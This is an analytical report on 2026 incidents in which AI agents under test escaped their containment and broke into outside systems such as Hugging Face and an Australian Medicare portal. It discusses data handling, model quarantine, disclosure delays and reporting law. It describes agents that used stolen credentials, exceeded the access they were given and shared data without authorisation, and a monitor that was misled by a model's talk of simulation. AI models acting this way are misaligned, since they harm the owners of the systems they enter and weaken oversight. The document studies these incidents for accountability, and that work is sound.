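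In a large case, an outside firm answerable to both sides could hold a sealed copy of the data and record everyone who opens it. But this gives another company a copy, which seems excessive for a few hundred rows from a small business. In a case that small, the business can keep the original and the developer can keep a hash of it, with a copy of the hash going to a regulator or a lawyer so that neither side can alter it unnoticed.

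Outside investigators need more than hashes. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation of such incidents requires complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and a way to search the training data. Removing names from the transcripts would protect the victims, but it can also change the behavior investigators are trying to measure. Anthropic's research model occasionally backed off from the attack when a company's real name was used, but never did after Anthropic replaced the name with an invented one and changed other details.

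A reasonable compromise is to start with masked transcripts and open the originals only for questions that depend on real details. Investigators can also work where the data is already stored, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. This is slower than sending files, but it avoids making another copy.

The victim can take similar care. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company analysed the attack on its own computers, so none of the credentials mentioned in its logs left its systems.

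### Research on illicitly obtained data

A developer that keeps data safely for investigators still faces the question of whether it may learn from that data. Computer scientists already face a similar question when criminals publish stolen passwords or a company's private messages. In 2017, Daniel Thomas and colleagues at Cambridge reviewed more than 20 papers that used data of illicit origin. They found that the papers dealt with the ethics inconsistently, and sometimes not at all, and that researchers overlooked legitimate reasons for their work.

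Researchers who use stolen data often defend it by saying that the data is already public and criminals are using it anyway, so their own careful use does no further harm. They may also have no other way to get such data. Stolen passwords, for example, show much better than a survey how people choose passwords, which helps websites reject weak ones.

These are fairly good arguments, but the data still describes people who never agreed to take part. A woman whose messages a thief published may reasonably feel wronged again when a university downloads them. Using stolen data can also make the theft seem more respectable, or encourage people to steal more in the hope that researchers will want it.

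In 2021, the bioethicists Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena argued for allowing research on hacked data under strict conditions. Among other requirements, researchers must have no legitimate way to get comparable data, the benefits must outweigh the risks, and an ethics committee must approve the study.

Most of the debate about research on stolen data assumes that someone other than the researcher took it. An AI developer studying data its own model took cannot argue that the data was already public, because the model's copy may be the first to leave the owner's systems. It also cannot argue that refusing to use the data would have no effect on future intrusions, because a developer whose products improve with stolen data has less reason to make its tests secure. It should therefore meet a stricter standard than a university that finds the same data online.

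### The Carna census

The Carna botnet is a useful test case because its creator seems to have had scientific aims and tried to be careful. In 2012, an anonymous researcher took control of about 420,000 poorly protected devices, many of them home routers with default passwords or none, and used them to scan almost the whole internet. The researcher published the results, about nine terabytes of data, in 2013. The program installed on the devices ran at low priority, left a note with a contact address, and disappeared when the device was restarted.

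The routers' owners had not consented to the researcher using their devices, and leaving a polite note does not change that. But other scientists then had to decide whether to use a map of the internet that already existed. Refusing could not undo the use of the routers, and most of the data was about machines rather than people's private lives.

The strongest objection to the census turned out to be that it was not very necessary. Thomas Krenc and colleagues examined it in 2014 and concluded that the data was real but had methodological flaws and lacked important documentation. They also noted that others had carried out legitimate scans of similar or larger size. In 2013, researchers at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a tool that could check one type of connection across nearly the whole internet in under 45 minutes from a single computer, without using anyone else's router.

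An analyst at AusCERT, an Australian security response team, obtained the list of hijacked devices from the anonymous researcher and shared entries with response teams elsewhere, who could try to get the devices secured. This was a better use of the list because it helped the people whom the researcher had wronged. A study of global internet traffic might have been just as valuable to science without helping them.

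### Four uses of the data

Helping the owner fix the flaw is the easiest use of the extracted data to justify, because the owner would nearly always want that help and it usually requires little of the data. A developer can tell a clinic which password worked and which table it opened without keeping the patients' names. The developer can also use its record of the model's actions to repair its own test environment.

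Training a model on extracted data is much harder to defend, because the developer can use an invented company's data instead. The best argument for training on the real data is that real incidents are rare, and a model might learn from them to stop when it reaches a stranger's system. But a simulation can teach this by presenting the model with the same decisions. Anthropic has already built simulated versions of its incidents for testing.

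Anthropic also trained an experimental version of Mythos 5 on more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits. Its median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model. The comparison used only 12 scenarios, each run five times, but it suggests that a developer can reduce biased reasoning without training on victims' records.

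Testing a monitor on the transcripts is easier to defend than training on them, because the monitor does not have to retain anything. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed. The model's references to a simulation had apparently misled the monitor. Such tests are valuable, and the developer can mask customers' details before running them.

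Publishing a transcript lets outsiders check the developer's account, which matters because Anthropic changed its own interpretation within two months. In July, Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations. That seems sensible, provided that the redactions are thorough. The Mythos 5 transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions, so even a small error rate could expose sensitive details. If a transcript contained 2,000 such details and the redactors caught 99.9% of them, about two would remain. The affected organisations should check the text before publication, since they are more likely than the redactors to recognise an internal server name or a customer.

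A developer should not use extracted data to advertise what its model can do, for example by showing customers a screenshot of a stranger's database, because this does nothing for the stranger. A safety report can also be an advertisement, since readers of an account of a model breaking into a famous company learn that the model is powerful. The developer should still warn people about a dangerous ability, but it can usually do so without showing the data. It should be just as willing to publish an incident that makes its model look clumsy.

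### Whether the model has to go

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the copies it could find elsewhere. Four days later, it found and shut down a little-used version from the same family that it had missed, which shows how hard it can be for a company to find every copy of its own model.

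OpenAI quarantined the model, keeping its weights, and may allow some uses again under restrictions. It seems to have done this because of how the model behaved, rather than because of anything the model had learned from Hugging Face's data. OpenAI continued to sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. These decisions may be consistent, because taking part did not change Sol's weights, and the public version has safeguards that the test version lacked.

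American regulators have required companies to delete models built from data they should not have used. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

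The main argument for such orders is that a company should not profit from wrongdoing. If Everalbum had only had to delete the photos, it could have kept the algorithms it developed with them. By the same reasoning, a developer that deliberately trains on a stolen database should not be able to delete the database and keep the improved model.

The argument for destroying a model is weaker when a few stolen rows enter a huge training set by accident. Suppose 300 rows from a clinic were a tiny part of the training text for a model that millions of people rely on. Destroying the model would do those people considerable harm, and the rows probably didn't improve it. But the clinic's patients would still have reason to complain if the model could reproduce their records.

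The developer can test whether the model has memorised the rows by trying to get it to produce them, but failing to extract a record does not prove that nobody else could. A model is more likely to memorise text it saw many times, so a record that appeared once among billions of documents is less worrying. Methods exist for making a model forget particular data, but researchers have often recovered material that these methods were supposed to remove.

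Retraining may take less work than it sounds, because developers save versions of a model during training. Anthropic's experiment with extra exercises started from a version of Mythos 5 saved partway through reinforcement learning. A developer that discovered it had used stolen data only in the last month of training could return to a version saved before that month. If the data was used near the beginning, the developer would have to repeat far more of the training.

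A model can also learn bad habits from an intrusion without memorising anything. If training rewards an agent for finishing a task with a stranger's password, the agent may become more willing to use other people's passwords, even after the developer has deleted that one. OpenAI's review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply during one of the research model's training runs. A developer whose model has learned such a habit should either retrain it from an earlier version or keep it out of use until further training has removed the habit and tests have confirmed this.

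Models derived from a withdrawn model need the same checks, because a model trained on another's answers can inherit its behaviour or memorised text. OpenAI was right to include derivatives in its shutdown, but deciding what counts as a derivative is not always easy. The internal model that reused the stolen key on July 19 belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. OpenAI says that the two were distinct and had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. Two such models could still share whatever they learned from the training they had in common, so a record memorised at that stage would be a problem for both.

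METR says investigators need to be able to run a suspect model, which they could not do if the developer destroyed it immediately. Quarantine is therefore a good first step, even when the model should eventually be deleted. Someone outside the company should have a say in when the quarantine ends, because a developer that has spent heavily on a model will be eager to decide that it is safe.

### What the companies have stated

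OpenAI has explained what it did with the research model, but it did not state in its technical report whether it had deleted or returned the data copied from Hugging Face, or whether it had kept that data out of training. It did state that the incident did not affect its own customers' data, but that assurance does not cover the data of Hugging Face's customers.

Anthropic's July account did not explain what would happen to the credentials and rows its models had copied, or rule out training on them.

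Neither omission shows that a company misused data. The preservation demand gives OpenAI a good reason to keep its evidence, and both companies may have told the owners more in private. But the people described in the data cannot know what was agreed on their behalf. Without revealing any records, a developer could tell them what kinds of data it still holds, why it needs the data, when it expects to delete it and whether it has trained any model on it.

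## What disclosure can and cannot repair

If a developer's model enters a clinic's system and the developer keeps quiet, the clinic cannot change the copied password, warn its patients or ask for compensation. A developer that discloses the incident may hope that doing so will also help defend the way it tests its models. When California sued OpenAI, the company replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The strength of that reply depends on whom the company told, how soon, and how much it left out.

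### Three acts with one name

People use the word "disclosure" for three different acts. In a *flaw report*, someone tells the maker or owner of software about a weakness in it. In an *incident notification*, someone tells an owner that a person or model has entered their system or taken their data. In *public disclosure*, someone informs regulators or the public.

Suppose an agent escapes a test and gets into a dental practice's computer system through a flaw in appointment software that 300 practices use. The software's maker needs a report of the flaw to write a patch. The practice needs to be notified of the incident so that it can check its records and change its passwords. The public needs to know that the developer failed to contain its test, so that people can press it to run the next one better. A patch does not recover records the agent has already copied, and the other 299 practices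 remain exposed if only the first is notified.

These acts can also conflict. If the developer publishes everything immediately, criminals can attack the other practices before the patch is ready. If it waits for the patch before telling anybody else, the agent's leftover files may stay on the practice's server for three months. The developer should immediately tell the practice what the agent did and how to make the system safe, and publish the details of the flaw later.

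### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have a well-established procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. This is a compromise between publishing immediately, which helps criminals, and telling only the maker, who may do nothing.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to release a patch before it publishes the details of a flaw. If a maker meets that deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days so that people can install the patch. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and makers deal with each other, normally publishes after 45 days.

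These deadlines suit a researcher who found the flaw on a private copy and has harmed nobody. Keeping the flaw secret for a while protects the software's users, because criminals may not know about it yet. After an intrusion, secrecy protects the owner only if the owner has been told. A 90-day deadline governs when to tell the public, so a developer that waited that long to tell a victim would be misusing it.

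### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government website is the best-documented case of a late notification. The company had asked an experimental model, which it never intended to release, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare statistics portal around four or five in the morning on June 19 (June 18 in California). The portal is a public website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme.

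OpenAI did not find out about the Medicare incident for almost two months. After the Hugging Face attack, it began reviewing old training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded the incident by August 12. It told Services Australia 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, by emailing the agency's address for security tips from the public. The whole delay was 83 days when both dates are counted in the same time zone. The usual figure of 84 combines the American date of the intrusion with the Australian date of the email.

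The government then added delays of its own. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and found the email on the afternoon of Friday, September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff began checking the reported flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a digest of press reports, adds that the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22.

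Some of this was slow, but an agency would handle a tip about a flaw in roughly this way. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to the inbox for such tips, so the staff first checked that the weakness existed. It was more urgent to find out what a stranger had already done with it.

OpenAI could have telephoned the government, though many organisations ask outsiders to write to a public security inbox, and few companies have ever had to tell a foreign government that an AI model has been inside its computers. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the incident. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it at the time.

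Speaking from New York on September 24, Australian time, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the intrusion. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and did so in an unacceptable way. He had spoken to Altman to express "extreme concern". The government began a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce, and the case went to a parliamentary committee. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not told the public before Albanese did.

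### What the model reached

In its September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI apologised publicly on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the apology. By this account, the model had run commands, written files and retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". OpenAI still found no sign that it had reached anyone's medical records.

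OpenAI may have discovered the credentials after sending the email, or it may have used the word "credentials" more broadly the second time. The difference matters because an owner can disable a copied password within minutes, but only if it knows about the copy. Unless OpenAI corrected itself in private, Services Australia had a false assurance about its credentials for 18 days.

OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. That is a respectable reason for some delay, since a mistaken warning could send investigators to the wrong machine. But after four weeks it sent only five paragraphs, and one of their assurances seems to have been wrong. OpenAI would have done better to tell the agency in August that a model had been in the portal, that nobody had yet checked whether it took any passwords, and that the agency should change them anyway.

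OpenAI now seems to agree. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

It is also uncertain how much of this was a break-in. Bot Mutiny summarises an analysis by The Record, which found that the portal had allowed guest access since March 2025 and that its own code sent visitors' requests through that route. The files the model wrote may have been images that the portal creates whenever someone asks for a chart. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's cyber security centre, told The Record that it was still unclear whether the events amounted to a hack.

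The Record published its analysis before OpenAI admitted that its model had run commands and retrieved credentials. Those actions are harder to explain as ordinary use. OpenAI's admission that the model gained non-public access is good evidence that it went somewhere it should not have. But neither OpenAI nor the government has released the activity logs, so outsiders cannot check either account.

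### The other three agencies

OpenAI was also concerned enough to investigate how its models had used three other Australian government sites. It told the Victorian health department on September 10, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on September 18 and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. The institute heard from OpenAI on the day Albanese made the Medicare case public.

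OpenAI said the institute's case fell below its threshold for disclosure because its agents' activity there "seemed consistent with public access". The statistics the agents downloaded do appear to have been public, but the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls.

A developer has to decide which attempts to report. Machines on the internet receive failed login attempts all day, and an owner notified of each one would stop reading the notices. Still, most owners would want to know that an AI company's model had deliberately tried to get past their controls, if only to check that it had failed. OpenAI chose the threshold for disclosure itself and did not explain in its apology what it was.

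### Measuring the delay

The length of a delay depends on whether one counts from the intrusion or from the day the developer discovered it. The dates below are in 2026, and the Medicare dates are Australian.

| Case | Access | Discovery by developer | Notice to owner | Publication | Delay from access | Delay from discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | 83 days | At least 29 days |
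| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | About July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | About 9 days | About a day |
| Evaluation incidents in Anthropic's first report | Between January and July | After July 23 | Late July | Late July | Under 7 months | About a week at most |
| Anthropic's January evaluation incident | January | August | August at the earliest | September | About 7 months or more | Unclear |
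| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | By October | October | October | At least 75 days | Unclear |

The time from access to disclosure matters more to the owner, because a copied password is just as dangerous whether or not the developer knows about the copy. The time from discovery to disclosure is a better guide to how willing the developer was to tell the owner. A developer with poor monitoring can discover the access late and still disclose it promptly.

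At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company would have notified the Australian government "within a matter of days or sooner". That fits how it handled the cases it found in July, if we count from discovery. But the owner of the machine that Claude took over in January waited about seven months, and the Philadelphia police waited more than two. Orr's standard is good for a company that has found an intrusion, but it doesn't help an owner whose case is recorded in a transcript no one has read.

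A rough calculation shows how much the search matters. Suppose a copied password has a 0.5% chance of being misused on any given day. Over 83 days, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − 0.995^83, or about 34%. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia on August 12, 54 days after the intrusion, the chance would have been about 24%, and if it had noticed and written within two days, 1%. On these invented numbers, prompt disclosure after the discovery would have removed less than a third of the risk, while better monitoring could have removed nearly all of it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and alerted a person to review it.

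OpenAI was much quicker to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion than the Services Australia one, although it discovered the two within a month of each other. By August it may simply have been overwhelmed by a large backlog of old runs to review. But Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and announced it, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting.

The owners who most need to hear from a developer are those who have noticed nothing. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's first report had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and might otherwise never have found out. A developer is also least likely to get caught in such cases, which makes Anthropic's decision to tell the two organisations more creditable.

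### What prompt disclosure achieves

People who think prompt disclosure makes these intrusions acceptable can point to two benefits. It helps the owner repair the damage, since a notice may be the only way to learn which files to check. It also makes the developer answerable. Albanese could not have complained to Altman, and Kwon would not have faced a parliamentary inquiry, if nobody had told the government what had happened.

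The third benefit is that other developers learn from the incident. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its part in it on July 21. On July 23, Anthropic started searching its own records, where it found incidents it had missed for months. OpenAI found the Australian cases through a review it began for the same reason. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had settled the matter privately, several owners might still not know that a model had been in their systems.

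These benefits make a strong case for disclosing an intrusion once it has happened, but they don't show that the intrusion was acceptable. If a locksmith wrote to say he would let himself into your flat on Tuesday to try out a new tool, you would tell him to stay out, even though he had told you everything in advance. Telling you beforehand would not give him permission, and neither would telling you afterwards, even if you then forgave him.

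Disclosure therefore mitigates a careless intrusion but does not undo it. A driver who scrapes your car and leaves a phone number has treated you much better than one who drives off, and you may think better of him for it. But you still want him to pay for the paint, and the note does not excuse him if he scraped the car because he was reading a message. Similarly, a developer that keeps quiet about a careless intrusion commits a second wrong, which prompt disclosure avoids.

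A company that often discloses accidents may also start to feel that disclosure makes carelessness acceptable. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres where some parents collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine, and lateness there roughly doubled. It stayed high after they dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt they were paying for a service.

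An apology could work like that fine if it became routine. A developer might send a template apology whenever a test leaks and regard the matter as closed, which would be easier than sealing the tests. This hasn't happened yet, because the apologies of 2026 have come with serious consequences. OpenAI faces a lawsuit and several investigations, and had to send a senior executive to Sydney. But the hundredth apology will get less attention than the first. One way to keep apologies from becoming permission to intrude is to check whether intrusions decline after each one.

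### More than 80 incidents and 28 in public

The developer usually decides what to disclose, so people can only judge the incidents it has chosen to describe. California's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control during OpenAI's testing, and the state's press release says "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI's public log listed only 28 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). If the state and OpenAI were counting the same kind of incident, the log covered roughly a third of those alleged.

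Some of the missing cases may not have involved anybody else's system. An agent can escape its developer's control by, for instance, reaching a forbidden part of the developer's own network, and an outsider has much less claim to hear about such a case. But Focal News reports that the unnamed victims in the complaint include a law enforcement agency, a federal agency, schools or colleges, and small businesses, so those cases did involve other people's systems.

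OpenAI may have told the owner about an incident even if it is missing from the public log. The California Attorney General complains of receiving redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents, which suggests that OpenAI had told at least some outsiders privately. OpenAI also says it notified the affected organisations. An owner may have good reasons to prefer private notice. A small business already harmed by a break-in it did not cause could also lose customers if the break-in made headlines.

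OpenAI could respect that wish and still publish, without naming anyone, the total number of cases, the kinds of organisation involved, how long each waited for notice and how many of the intrusions reached data. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the 28 published cases are typical or whether the company left out dull or embarrassing ones. A regulator could check the full list in confidence. California says that OpenAI refused to give it that list and, as Headwaters Wire reports, that it "failed to substantially comply" with the state's September subpoena. No court has yet ruled on either allegation.

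### Whether punishing candour discourages it

A developer could reply that it is dangerous to punish companies for what they admit. A company that searches its old transcripts, finds an intrusion and reports it may end up in court, and it would have had nothing to report if it had never searched. California's figure of more than 80 came from OpenAI. Alabama has also subpoenaed the company, and the subpoena defines the July intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's own blog post as it stood on August 6 (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Cautious lawyers who read that subpoena will advise other developers to disclose less.

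A serious worry is that hiding an intrusion may cost a developer less than disclosing it. Suppose disclosure costs $10 million in legal fees and lost business, while hiding the intrusion carries a 10% chance of getting caught and paying $50 million. Hiding then costs $5 million on average, so a developer that cared only about money would hide the intrusion. To make disclosure the cheaper choice, lawmakers would have to raise the penalty for hiding above $100 million, reduce the cost of disclosure, or improve the chance of catching developers that hide intrusions. The real chance of getting caught may be lower than 10%, since many owners notice nothing.

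But the worry applies only to punishment for what a company admits, and much of California's complaint is that OpenAI admitted too little. If a court fines a company for stonewalling an investigation, other companies have more reason to cooperate. The state also objects to how OpenAI tested its models. If being open about unsafe testing protected a company from all consequences, companies could use disclosure as a licence to test unsafely, as its critics fear.

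American aviation has a sensible compromise. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA. The aviation regulator may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it normally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the regulator has found in violation in the previous five years.

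A similar scheme for AI developers could reduce the fine the first time a test leaked into someone else's system, if the developer told the system's owner within days. The developer would still pay for the clean-up, and a second leak through the same kind of mistake would get no reduction. This would reward companies for searching their records for leaks, without letting them treat disclosure as a substitute for containment.

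### What the law requires

Several laws already set deadlines for reporting incidents, but most of them were written with the victim in mind.

| Rule | Who has to report | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Whoever is responsible for personal data | A breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours, to the regulator |
| EU network security law (NIS2) | Providers of important services | A significant incident affecting their services | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 |
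| Australia's data breach scheme | Organisations that hold personal information | A breach likely to cause serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay, to the authorities |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the most powerful models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

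The first three rules make the organisation that was broken into responsible for reporting the breach. That is reasonable when the intruder is a criminal, who is unlikely to report it, but it works badly when the intruder is a well-known company with a complete record of what its model did, because the organisation may not know that anything has happened. A European clinic's 72 hours to report a breach start only when it becomes aware of it, so a developer that stays silent also keeps the breach from the clinic's regulator and patients.

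The two AI laws impose duties on developers, but mainly for much worse events. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare intrusion would almost certainly not qualify. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is stricter and calls for a report to officials within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. None of these rules clearly requires developers to tell a system's owner that their model entered it.

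Australia may fill the gap first. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI has also promised a taskforce of outside experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of 2026. The company's experience is useful, but lawmakers should keep in mind that OpenAI set up the taskforce.

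If the deadline for disclosure starts when the developer discovers an intrusion, a developer can avoid it by not looking. OpenAI could have met a 72-hour rule in the Medicare case and Services Australia would still have waited nearly two months to be told. The law would therefore also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run and search the records afterwards.
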